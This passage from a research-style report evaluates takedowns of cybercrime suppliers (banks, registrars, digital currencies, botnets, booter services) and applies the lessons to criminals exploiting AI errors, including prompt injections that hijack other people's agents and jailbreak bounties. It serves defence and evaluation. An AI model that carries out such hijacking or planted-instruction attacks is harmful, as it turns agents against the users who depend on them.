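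This holdback makes losing an account expensive. If a merchant sells $500,000 of goods a month and the bank holds back a tenth for six months, the bank holds $300,000 at any time. The merchant may lose all of it if the bank closes the account because of a complaint. Replacing the account also takes longer than replacing a domain, which takes minutes. Levchenko and colleagues could not find any company that would open even an indirect account, through a middleman, in less than five days.

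Criminals who sell to the public also can't easily do without card payments. At one large online pharmacy, card networks carried over 95 per cent of revenue. In the West, only Visa and Mastercard reach enough of these customers, and both can fine a bank or expel it for breaking their rules. The two companies therefore have power over banks in countries where the police might not act, or where selling the goods may be legal.

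Levchenko and colleagues proposed using the customers' banks instead. If American card issuers refused certain kinds of payment to the few banks on the list, the trade would lose most of its income. Defenders could update the list with a few test purchases, faster than merchants could open new accounts. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments this way.

### What happened when brand owners complained

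Brand owners and card networks put pressure on the merchants' banks. A brand owner would order its own product from a suspicious site, and the card network would use the payment to identify the merchant's bank. The network then told the bank to deal with the merchant or face a fine. In June 2011, Visa also classed online pharmacies as high risk, raised its fines and set stricter conditions for banks that took on such merchants.

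McCoy and colleagues followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes over two years. They tried to place 676 orders, 429 of which succeeded, and obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, a merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint about it.

The researchers looked at the first order merchants placed after each account went out of use. The table gives the number of accounts in brackets.

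| Next order | Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove merchants away from their banks. But pharmacies that received complaints were no more likely than other pharmacies to stop taking payments altogether, since most found another bank. The software sellers did worse, although 16 accounts are too few to prove it.

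The sellers' own statements strengthen the case for software. In late November 2011, the operators of one programme, OEMPay, told affiliates that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM is the trade's name for pirated software), and a week later reported that all such programmes had closed. Pharmacy affiliates suffered too, but their programmes mostly survived. One affiliate complained in March 2012 that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

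McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to how persistently companies complained. One large software maker complained about every programme that sold its products and pursued each new merchant account as it opened, so a bank that accepted one of these merchants could expect trouble almost immediately. The pharmacy trade was larger and richer, and the complaints covered less of it.

The supply of banks was also less fixed than the earlier study suggested. Over the two years, the researchers' orders went through 30 banks, five of which handled only one or two orders. Pharmacies that had relied on banks in Azerbaijan and Latvia later used banks in Mauritius, Georgia and China. A defender should therefore treat a count of willing suppliers as temporary, because pressure on the current ones lets others charge more for the same service.

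### How merchants fought back

| Countermeasure | How it helped the merchant | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for phone calls, photo ID or prescriptions | Made test purchases harder | Real customers gave up |
| Selling only to existing customers | Kept test buyers out | All sales to new customers |
| Dropping the complaining company's products | Removed that company's grounds for complaint | A smaller range |
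| Replacing brand-name drugs with generic ones | Avoided trademark claims | Customers might not recognise the names |
| Disguising the type of business | Hid illegal sales from the card network | Banks closed the account once they noticed |
| Taking other forms of payment | Avoided card networks | Few customers followed |

Some of these measures reduced the programmes' own sales, which was what the brand owners wanted. After one pharmacy programme began asking new customers for photo ID, an affiliate reported that only about 10 per cent of orders went through. In an earlier study of such pharmacies, repeat orders made up about 30 per cent of sales, so a shop that turned away all new customers could lose more than two-thirds of its business.

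Other measures worked better. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks, though they still sold other firms' software. Any of those firms could have complained too, but nobody had organised them.

Pharmacies commonly began to disguise their card payments. Every card payment carries a code for the merchant's line of business. In 2010 almost 90 per cent of pharmacy payments had the right code, but by mid-2012 nearly 70 per cent had a wrong one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Levchenko and colleagues had suggested that customers' banks block payments to particular kinds of business, and false codes defeat such a block. But a false code is also riskier for the merchant, because it breaks the card network's rules whatever the goods are, so a bank can close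 the account without a complaint from a brand owner.

The intervention therefore depended on three things besides the small number of banks. Anyone could identify an account by making a purchase of a few tens of dollars, the card networks could punish the bank behind it, and the brand owners had a commercial reason to keep buying and complaining. If any of these had been missing, the same banks might have gone on serving the trade. Victims of ordinary fraud are less well placed to do this, because each has lost only a little and few would pay for months of test purchases.

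### Domains that criminals could easily replace

Every fake shop needs a domain, and a few registrars sold a large share of the domains spammers used, so registrars also looked like a chokepoint. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) studied two attempts to use them as one.

For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could register a Chinese (.cn) domain for one yuan, about 10 to 15 US cents. In December 2009, the organisation that runs .cn began to require paper documents, and the lowest price rose to about $10. Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost immediately and turned to Russian ones, though they had enough .cn domains to last another six weeks. The total volume of spam did not change. This is displacement, the shift of offenders to other targets, methods or suppliers after an intervention.

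The American registrar eNom took a more selective approach. From September 2010, the company LegitScript helped it identify illegal pharmacies. Liu and colleagues found 14,286 pharmacy domains in spam, of which 1,223 were registered through eNom. eNom suspended 67 per cent of its share, which was less than 6 per cent of the total. One pharmacy programme moved about 100 domains to another registrar within three days, apparently to save them.

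Slow responses were also a problem. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that spammers used each domain for less than six days on average, so a registrar that takes a week to respond will often remove a domain the spammer has already stopped using.

Makers of luxury goods went to court instead. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) tracked Google results for 16 brands and product types for eight months and found 7,484 shops selling counterfeits. Court papers showed that two firms working for the brands had seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but the researchers saw them seize only 290 of the tracked shops, or 3.9 per cent.

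| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Shops seized | 214 | 76 |
| Average life before seizure | 58–68 days | 48–56 days |
| Shops whose visitors the sellers sent to a new shop | 130 | 57 |
| Average time before they did so | 7 days | 15 days |

A shop that sells for about two months and then closes for a week loses roughly a tenth of its selling time. Even one that closes for 15 days loses only about a fifth. Some sellers lost no time. For example, one campaign switched its fake Chanel shop to a new domain before the brand seized the old one.

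Wang and colleagues estimate that seizing a domain can cost a brand 50 to 100 times what a criminal pays for a new one. The brands reduced this cost by seizing hundreds or thousands of domains at once, but waiting to assemble a batch gave each shop longer to trade. Large seizure totals are therefore poor evidence of success. ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, announced that it and ten foreign agencies had seized 706 domains in one holiday-season operation. That is less than a tenth of the number of shops Wang and colleagues found for just 16 brands and product types.

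The approach used against pirated software might not have worked for these brands. Wang and colleagues found that each counterfeit shop dealt directly with payment companies, whereas an affiliate programme handles payments for all its shops. Closing one account might therefore stop only one shop in a counterfeiting campaign. Defenders have to find the chokepoint again for each trade, even when the goods look the same to a customer.

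A dominant supplier can also be less important than its market share suggests. In *Orchestrated Crime*, Neisius and Clayton (2014) studied investment websites that pay early investors with later investors' money. One company sold 75 per cent of the kits for building these sites, and Neisius and Clayton suggest that the authorities start with the kit suppliers. But a kit cost only $145, and closing the company would not remove the copies already sold. Whether the company was a chokepoint depended on how quickly a rival could write a replacement.

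### Digital currencies and the limits of the lesson

Many of these investment frauds took payment in digital currencies, as did criminals who sold services to each other. The authorities closed two of the largest of these currencies, which provides a test of whether payments are still a chokepoint when nobody pays by card.

E-gold let people buy digital grams of gold and pay each other with them. Mullan (2016), in *E-gold*, found that Ponzi schemes were a substantial source of e-gold's business. According to Blockworks' *Before Bitcoin* (2025), a US judge ruled in 2008 that e-gold was a money transmitter, and the company and its executives pleaded guilty to operating without a licence. According to Idan Aharoni of the security company RSA, cited in Softpedia's *Experts Share Insight on How Liberty Reserve Takedown Affects Cybercriminals*, fraudsters began moving to WebMoney, a Russian service,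 almost as soon as the authorities acted against e-gold in 2007.

Liberty Reserve, based in Costa Rica, was larger. Finance Magnates' *After the Demise of Liberty Reserve, Co-Founder Vladimir Kats Pleads Guilty* reports the prosecutors' figures of more than a million users, about 55 million transactions and over $6 billion in suspected criminal proceeds. When the US government closed Liberty Reserve in May 2013, its users lost access to their balances. Krebs on Security (2013) found many forum members who reported losing tens of thousands of dollars.

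They were soon discussing where to go next. Krebs on Security expected WebMoney to benefit most, because most of these criminals already had accounts there. A few months later, after what Dark Reading's *Cyber Criminals Find New Online Currency Service* calls a temporary lull, Aharoni saw them moving to Perfect Money, a Panamanian service. Nobody seems to have measured this shift, and Aharoni is the main source for both migrations, but the reports agree that criminals quickly found a replacement.

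A currency run by one company has only one supplier, so a single closure affects every user. But it is easy to replace, because two criminals who want to trade need only agree on another service. A shop that sells to the public cannot switch so easily, because its customers already have cards and most will buy elsewhere rather than learn to use an unfamiliar currency. This would explain why the pirated software sellers failed when they tried PayPal and Bitcoin. Card payments were therefore a chokepoint largely because of customers' habits, and a crime whose victims pay in some other way may not have the same weakness.

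Other services became more cautious around the time Liberty Reserve closed. Perfect Money stopped accepting new American customers and closed some of its busiest accounts. Mt. Gox, then the main place to buy and sell Bitcoin, began to ask anyone who deposited money for identification. WebMoney had already barred new American customers in March 2013, which Krebs on Security attributes to new US Treasury rules on virtual currencies. A legal rule that applies to every service may disrupt criminals more than closing one service, just as raising the price of all domains would disrupt spammers more than raising the price of Chinese domains alone.

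Bitcoin has no central company that could be shut down. In 2013 many criminals disliked it because its value changed so fast, and one forum member imagined being paid $1,000 and finding it worth $600 the next morning. Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, largely remove that problem. But most bring back a central company, as e-gold had, and the issuers of the largest can freeze coins held at a particular address. A freeze works only if the issuer acts before the thief swaps the coins for something else, which can take minutes, whereas card networks had weeks to act.

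Exchanges, which turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, are a more promising place to intervene because many criminals eventually need one. Exchanges can check customers' identities and hold suspicious funds. But a single exchange that skips these checks could serve a great many criminals, as Liberty Reserve did. Besides counting exchanges, defenders need to know how much money the careless ones can handle and whether their banks would cut them off.

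Ransomware weakens the lesson further, because being able to block a payment is of limited use when the victim wants it to go through. A shopper who can't pay by card goes to another shop, but a company that has lost its files may buy cryptocurrency for the first time to get them back. An exchange that blocked the purchase would keep the money from the criminal, but it might also leave the victim without the files.

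## Measuring whether a takedown worked

Removing a supplier that many criminals depend on doesn't always reduce crime. As with the counterfeit shops, the number of domains seized is a poor guide to the result. An analyst needs to know how many fewer people became victims, how long the reduction lasted and whether the offenders moved elsewhere.

### Comparing the fall with a baseline

Suppose victims report 1,000 cases of a fraud each week, and reports fall to 700 after police close one of the fraudsters' suppliers. The police can claim a 30 per cent reduction only if the baseline, the number of reports expected without the closure, is 1,000. If the fraud always falls by a fifth at that time of year, the baseline is 800 and the reduction is only 12.5 per cent. If the fraud was growing by 1 per cent a week, the baseline after ten weeks is about 1,105, so a return to 1,000 reports would still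 be an improvement.

A comparison group makes the baseline more reliable. Ideally, it is a country or a set of victims that the takedown did not affect but that normally follows the same trend.

How long a reduction lasts matters as much as how large it is. A 50 per cent fall that lasts two weeks prevents one normal week's worth of crime, while a 10 per cent fall that lasts a year prevents about five. An evaluation that measured only the first week would wrongly favour the intervention that produced the 50 per cent fall.

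Analysts also have to look for displacement. If the closed supplier handled 300 attacks a week and its rivals gain 200, the takedown has prevented only 100 a week. Offenders may switch to another kind of attack, in which case a study that counts only the first kind will overstate the takedown's effect.

The best outcomes to measure are victims' losses and criminals' revenue, but these are often hidden. Thomas and colleagues also suggest tracking the prices of criminal services, how easily suppliers replace what they lose, and how much criminals get out of a resource before it stops working.

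### How much spam did the McColo shutdown stop?

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several large spam botnets. On 11 November 2008, its two internet providers disconnected it after the *Washington Post* showed them what McColo was hosting. The infected computers lost contact with the servers that controlled them, and spam fell worldwide.

Reported falls in spam ranged from 5 to 90 per cent, according to *Another one bytes the dust* by Spamhaus, which publishes lists of computers that send spam. Spamhaus itself saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 per cent. Google (2009) saw spam drop by 70 per cent, while Thomas and colleagues cite a Symantec report for a drop of over 35 per cent.

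It attributes the low figures to where people counted spam. Many companies use a blocklist to refuse email from known botnet computers, and some counted only the spam that got past it. Suppose a company is sent 80 spam emails from botnets and 20 from other sources, and its blocklist stops 95 per cent of the botnet spam and nothing else. Before the shutdown, 24 emails get through. If the shutdown removes 60 of the botnet emails, 21 emails get through afterwards. Delivery attempts have fallen by 60 per cent, but the spam that gets past the blocklist has fallen by only 12.5 per cent.

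Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found similar differences at one British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One of its filters, which rejected email to addresses that did not exist, had stopped as many as 900,000 emails on some days but stopped only about 50,000 a day after the shutdown, a fall of up to 94 per cent. Total spam fell by less. Genuine email volume stayed fairly steady, which makes it a useful comparison, because a network fault or a quiet week would probably have reduced genuine email as well as spam.

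The 60 to 70 per cent figures are therefore the best estimates of the fall in spam sent, and the lower ones may be accurate counts of something else. The evidence that the shutdown caused the fall is also unusually good. On 15 November, McColo briefly got back online through another company, and Spamhaus reports that its botnets started sending spam again. They lost contact again when that connection was cut a few hours later.

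The reduction did not last. According to Google, spam rose 156 per cent from November to January, which would put it at about 77 per cent of its old level. Google (2009) later reported that spam had fully recovered by the second half of March. eWeek notes that Symantec's MessageLabs dated the recovery to February. If spam rose steadily between Google's measurements, the shutdown prevented about as much spam as was normally sent in five weeks.

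That was a substantial benefit from disconnecting one company, but it was not permanent. Many of the controllers had moved to McColo from another American host that closed shortly before, and Spamhaus saw some of them move to Russia within days. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87 per cent of spam-sending regions temporarily sent less, but the total still recovered. Counting improved regions would have made the shutdown's effect look far more lasting than it was.

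### The MegaD botnet's two-week recovery

MegaD, also called Mega-D, became one of the biggest sources of spam after McColo closed. In November 2009 the security company FireEye led an effort to remove MegaD's control servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mega-D spam count zeroes out after FireEye botnet takedown* reports that the botnet's share of all spam fell from almost one email in eight to less than 0.1 per cent, so the takedown was almost a complete success as measured that week.

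*Insights from the Inside*, by Cho, Caballero and colleagues, tracks how the MegaD botnet recovered from the takedown. The researchers had infiltrated it ten days earlier with programs that imitated infected computers and collected the templates MegaD used to write its emails. One template server survived the takedown, but its contents did not change for a week. Then new templates appeared that pointed to a new server. Sixteen days after the takedown, MegaD was sending more spam than before.

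Cho and colleagues infer that the owners had no spare hosting and needed a week to set some up. The surviving servers may have redirected the old infected computers, but the researchers think the owners more likely infected new ones through a pay-per-install service. At $6 per thousand, the lowest price the researchers mention, 100,000 infected computers would cost $600, so infected computers were too cheap to be a chokepoint.

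Some botnet takedowns have lasted longer. Thomas and colleagues count the operations against Rustock and Waledac as successes, but the owners of Mariposa and Grum regained control of their botnets.

### Fake accounts, phone numbers and an arrest

Twitter once disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them to spammers. According to Thomas and colleagues, this worked at first, but Twitter did nothing to make new accounts harder to register, and merchants were selling accounts again within two weeks.

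Google tried to make the accounts more expensive to produce. Merchants had passed about a quarter of its phone checks with internet phone numbers, which were often free. Google blocked the free providers that criminals abused most and limited verifications through certain mobile networks. The price of accounts rose by 30 to 40 per cent, but merchants continued to sell them.

Whether such a rise prevents crime depends on the buyer's profit margin. In the earlier worked example, each attempt brought in five cents and cost one. If the whole cent was spent on accounts, a 40 per cent rise would reduce daily profit from $400 to $360, so the criminal would carry on. The same rise would stop a spammer who was making a profit of less than 0.4 cents on each attempt. A price increase is still better evidence than a count of closed accounts, because it shows replacements have become harder to supply.

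Arresting a supplier can remove one product while rivals keep selling the same service. In 2013 Russian police arrested the alleged author of Blackhole, then the leading exploit kit. Thomas and colleagues report that a series of new kits replaced it, but they give no infection figures from before and after the arrest. They also call arrest the most lasting solution to cybercrime, which is hard to reconcile with this example. An arrest may stop one person for good but may do little for victims if customers can switch to a rival.

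### Arrests and seizures in the booter market

Booters, services that flood a target with traffic for a fee, have provided the best evidence on police action because their attacks are frequent and researchers can count many of them from outside. Booters commonly use reflection attacks, which trick other people's computers into sending traffic to the victim. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted these attacks using honeypots, decoy computers that attackers mistake for ones they can use. When an attacker tried to use the honeypots for a reflection attack, the researchers recorded it.

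They fitted a statistical model to weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + effect of an event

Attacks trended upward by about 1 per cent a week. The seasonal terms allowed for differences between months, with a separate term for Easter because attacks rise in school holidays. An event's effect is the gap between the recorded number of attacks and the number the rest of the model predicts. For example, the effect of an FBI operation in December 2018 was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, attacks were roughly 32 per cent below the predicted number.

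Five events coincided with significant falls. The last column multiplies each fall by its duration.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Normal weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Seizure of the Webstresser booter and arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
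| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three people, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Collier and colleagues consider the FBI operation the most effective, but by this calculation the HackForums closure prevented more attacks relative to the baseline. The owner of HackForums, a large English-language forum, shut its booter section after a phone call with an FBI agent. The closure made booters harder to find and removed a place where customers compared them. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members but closed in April 2018.

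Sentencing had less consistent effects. The fall after the Mirai sentencing was 47 per cent in Poland but too small to distinguish from chance in France and Russia. The eight weeks end just as the FBI operation begins, so nobody can tell how long the fall would have lasted without it.

The method used for the whole table could produce coincidental matches. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell below the model's prediction, then matched them to known events, and they list about a dozen police actions and court cases in those three years. The effects of different events may also overlap. In December 2016, while attacks were still low after the HackForums closure, police in several countries arrested 34 suspected booter users, which may have prolonged the fall.

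Differences between countries make it less likely that attacks changed by coincidence after a takedown. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell by 24 per cent in the United States and 29 per cent in Germany, but there was no clear fall in Russia, where Western police have little reach. In the Netherlands, attacks rose by 146 per cent, which Collier and colleagues attribute to reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. A researcher who used only Dutch data would have concluded that the seizure more than doubled attacks.

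### Where the booters' customers went

The FBI seized 15 domains, but some were duplicates or already out of use, and only seven booters went offline. These included two of the three largest. The remaining one ended up with about 60 per cent of the market, according to attack counts that booters publish on their own websites. Smaller booters also gained customers, though an influx of users can overwhelm a small service and stop it working.

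Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters came back under a similar name. From then on, the booters' own counts kept rising while the honeypots showed little growth. Collier and colleagues think attackers were moving from reflection attacks to botnets that send traffic directly, which honeypots can't detect. If so, the honeypot data alone would have overstated the operation's success.

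*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly returned on a new domain. Collier and colleagues note that this effect was smaller than the one they found, possibly because the data covered too few months to account for seasonal variation.

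Customers could find another booter more easily than another way to pay. After PayPal cut off the booter vDOS, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

### Warning adverts in Britain

The British campaign against booters shows why a comparison group matters. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal.

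During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues indexed attacks in both countries to 100 in June 2016 and compared the slopes of the two trends. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown no benefit, because attacks on British targets did not fall.

| | Slope in 2017 | Slope during the adverts |
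|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | −0.1 |

If the British trend had steepened as much as the American one, its slope would have been 4.7. The United States is a good comparison because the two countries share a language and many online communities, and their attack numbers had previously moved together.

A British court also sentenced a teenager over vDOS just as the adverts began. But in the model, the sentencing affected attacks in Britain for only three weeks, so it could not explain a pause of more than six months. Collier and colleagues argue that the adverts deterred new customers more than existing ones, many of whom believed that booters were effectively legal. Attacks began to grow again a few months after the campaign ended.

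*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that the British advertising campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. It adds that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed short-term results, so the British success may not be easy to repeat.

### The global takedown of 2022 and 2023

Vu and colleagues studied a much larger operation by American, British and Dutch police. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023, a second wave took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in the first. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. The researchers worked with the police and hosted the page that visitors to the seized sites saw, so they could count those visitors directly.

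The first wave looks very different depending on the measure used. Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned and 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. The returning booters' new sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than their old ones, which suggests that the takedown badly damaged these booters. Yet the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks.

One reason is that two major booters survived both waves, and they accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported. New, smaller services also appeared. Customers had little trouble finding alternatives, since a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other.

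Vu and colleagues measured attacks using two honeypot networks (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the booters' own counts. They fitted the same kind of model as Collier and colleagues, and the last two columns give its results as percentages, converted in the same way. UDP attacks include the reflection attacks that booters often use, while TCP attacks use other methods.

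| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Simple fall | Modelled fall after the first wave | Modelled fall at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% | 37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% | No clear change |
| NETSCOUT, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% | 18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | 20% | No clear change | 20% |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% | No clear change |

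In the Hopscotch and NETSCOUT data, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, as they did after the largest booter takedown police had attempted. Police had chosen December for that takedown partly because they expected attacks to rise over the holidays. The data include only two Christmases, which gives the model little basis for estimating how attacks normally change at that time of year.

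The takedown probably had some effect, because AmpPot and the booters' own counts show a clear fall in attacks in 2022 but not in 2021. An effect on UDP attacks but not on TCP attacks also fits what police would expect from closing booters. But Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may combine the takedown's effect with seasonal effects, so the estimates are best treated as an upper limit.

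Even at that limit, the first wave seems to have achieved less than the FBI's 2018 operation, although police seized more than three times as many domains in the first wave. A 39 per cent fall lasting six weeks removes as many attacks as normally occur in 2.3 weeks, compared with 3.2 weeks in 2018. Both studies used the Hopscotch honeypots, and both estimates are uncertain.

The second wave had no clear effect on attacks in any of the datasets. All 11 booters returned, half of them within 42 hours. The nine that police had seized before were better prepared and typically had a site running an hour after registering a new domain. Operators seemed to be moving away from American companies, which had registered 88 per cent of the domains seized in the first wave but 69 per cent of those in the second.

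The second wave had no clear effect, but it may have had a modest benefit that the data were too noisy to show. The estimate from AmpPot data was a fall of 33 per cent, with a plausible range from a fall of 58 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent.

Some effects might last longer than the fall in attacks. Vu and colleagues found forum members more worried about arrest than in an earlier study, and far less likely to claim that booters are legal. Two operators openly quit, and others left quietly. These changes could gradually leave fewer people willing to run booters, but no such effect is visible yet in the attack figures.

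### Takedowns since 2024

Vu and colleagues report that police seized a popular booter review site in November 2024 and that a December operation seized 27 booters, led to three arrests and identified 300 users. Their attack data end in June 2023, so they can report only what the authorities announced about these later operations.

LockBit, a ransomware group, had a website running again a week after police in several countries disrupted it in 2024. That is evidence that the group survived, but it does not show how many victims LockBit could still attack or how many would pay. After the takedown of Moobot, a botnet of hacked routers, scans for routers with unchanged default passwords fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

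Since 2024, police or companies have also acted against the phishing services LabHost, RaccoonO365 and Lighthouse, the malware-testing service AVCheck, and Huione, a marketplace where fraudsters could find money launderers. Judging whether these actions reduced crime requires measures that include each service's rivals:

| Type of service | Evidence that closing it worked | Displacement to check for |
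|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Fewer people give their passwords to fake sites of any kind | Customers move to another kit or service |
| Malware testing | Anti-virus products catch more new malware on its first day | Malware makers test privately |
| Laundering marketplace | Laundering costs more, and less stolen money gets through in total | Launderers advertise on another marketplace |

If police seize a phishing service's domains and 9,000 of its 10,000 customers subscribe to a rival within a month, the number of stolen passwords might barely change. A bank or email provider that records how its customers lose their passwords could detect this, but the police might not.

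### The interventions compared

The recovery times below run from the intervention until the activity returned to its earlier or expected level, unless the table says otherwise.

| Intervention | Immediate effect | Recovery time | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo disconnected, 2008 | 60–70% less spam sent | About four months | Botnet owners needed new hosting and newly infected computers |
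| MegaD's servers removed, 2009 | Its share of spam fell from almost 1 in 8 to under 0.1% | 16 days | Hosting took a week to replace, and infected computers were cheap |
| Twitter's purge of fake accounts | Several million accounts disabled | Merchants selling again within two weeks | Registering new accounts was no harder than before |
| Google's limits on phone numbers | Account prices rose 30–40% | Not reported | Free numbers became scarcer, but merchants could still buy SIM cards |
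| Arrest of Blackhole's alleged author, 2013 | The leading kit disappeared | Not measured | Rival kits replaced it |
| HackForums booter market closed, 2016 | 30% fewer attacks | 13 weeks | Customers found it harder to find and compare booters |
| British warning adverts, 2017–18 | Attacks stopped growing | Growth resumed a few months after the adverts ended | New customers learned that booters were illegal |
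| Webstresser seized, 2018 | 21% fewer attacks | 3 weeks | Other booters replaced it |
| FBI booter operation, 2018 | 32% fewer attacks | 10 weeks | It closed two of the three largest booters |
| Global booter takedown, first wave, 2022 | 13–43% fewer attacks in the sources with a clear fall | About six weeks | Two major booters survived and new ones appeared |
| Global booter takedown, second wave, 2023 | No clear change in attacks | Half the sites back within 42 hours | Operators were better prepared |

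## Choosing interventions against the exploitation of AI errors

The effects of booter takedowns wore off within weeks because customers could easily find another supplier. To do better against a trade in AI errors, defenders can intervene at five points: the developer who can fix the model, the accounts that give access to it, the registries and stores that supply agents with code and add-ons, the payments that agents make, and cash-out. For each point, they need to know who controls it, how criminals could get round a new measure, and how much the measure would burden legitimate users.

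### What each measure does to the profit

In the worked example, twenty buyers shared an error that cost $20,000 to find. Together they made $8,000 a day and broke even after two and a half days. The table changes one number at a time.

| Measure | Change in the example | Combined daily profit | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $8,000 | 2.5 |
| Fast fix | The error lasts two days | $8,000 until the fix | Never (they lose $4,000) |
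| Dearer accounts | An attempt costs 5 cents, not 1 | $0 | Never |
| Limits on each account | Half as many attempts a day | $4,000 | 5 |
| Better filters | Half as many attempts succeed | $3,000 | 6.7 |
| Spending limits | The average theft is $100, not $200 | $3,000 | 6.7 |
| Harder cash-out | Criminals keep a tenth of the money, not half | $0 | Never |

Three of these measures remove the profit completely, but they are the hardest to achieve. Google's limits on phone numbers raised the price of fake accounts by at most about 40 per cent, and the same rise in the cost of an attempt would delay break-even here only from 2.5 to 2.8 days. To cut the criminals' share to a tenth, defenders would have to make laundering so difficult that it took 90 cents of every stolen dollar.

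Modest measures work much better in combination. Suppose the developer takes a week to fix the error. With no other measure, the buyers make $36,000. Doubling the cost of an attempt cuts that to $22,000, and halving the success rate cuts it to $1,000. If defenders do both, the buyers lose $13,000. The combination is powerful because the margin between income and cost on each attempt is small. Together, the two measures cut it from four cents (five cents of income minus one of cost) to half a cent (two and a half minus two).

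### Who controls each point

| Point | Who controls it | In force in late 2026 | How criminals could replace it | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Testing before release, filters, some bounties | Another error or another model | Harmless requests refused |
| Accounts and API access | AI and cloud companies | Terms of use, monitoring, identity checks on some services | Stolen keys, resold accounts, open-weight models | Privacy, and sometimes a wrongly closed account |
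| Registries and add-on stores | The organisations that run them | Bans on some names, removal of malicious code | New names, other stores, bought "verified" status | Quick publication |
| Agents' payments | Agent makers, banks, card networks | Ordinary refund rules, and limits that vary by product | Many small payments, or theft of data instead | Convenience |
| Cash-out | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, stablecoin issuers | Identity checks, frozen accounts | New money mules, careless exchanges | Delayed payments |

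The developer of a hosted model is in the best position to act, since one change protects every customer. But stronger filters also flag more harmless texts. Nassi (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, trained a detector to recognise one kind of planted instruction. It cut the attack's success rate from 34.3 to 3.0 per cent, which would be enough to turn the buyers' profit into a loss. At that setting, the detector flagged about 5 per cent of harmless texts by mistake, so an agent that read 40 harmless documents a day would stop needlessly about twice a day. Existing detectors did badly on these attacks until Nassi supplied examples to train on, so developers can't rely on a filter to stop a kind of attack its makers haven't seen.

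### Paying people to report errors

A bounty gives a finder a legal buyer. In the earlier example, the finder sold an error to twenty criminals for $3,000 each, or $60,000 in total, so a bounty would have to come close to that after allowing for the risk of arrest. The bounty could be smaller if the developer fixed errors quickly. If fixes usually came within two days of an error's first use, the twenty criminals could earn at most $16,000 in total and would have no reason to pay the finder more. A dishonest finder could still sell an error and then report it.

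*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting security flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that addressed AI, 71 per cent accepted reports of prompt injection, 27 per cent accepted reports of jailbreaks and 17 per cent accepted reports of hallucinations. Few companies therefore accept reports of invented package names, which are hallucinations and the best-measured error that criminals could exploit.

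OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty in March for safety problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws. It pays for text that hijacks another person's agent and for ways to evade account bans. It doesn't cover jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds of jailbreak.

A hijack qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This spares staff from checking flukes, but criminals don't need attacks that reliable. An attack that hijacked one agent in ten wouldn't qualify but could still be very profitable. A better rule for this purpose would also consider how many agents an attack could reach and how much it could steal.

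Criminals gain the most from errors that several models share, and these are also the most tedious errors to report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Their forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Companies that receive a report do not normally pass it on, so someone who finds an error in five companies' models has to report it five times. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. How much it helps will depend on how many of them act on the reports.

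### How long fixes take

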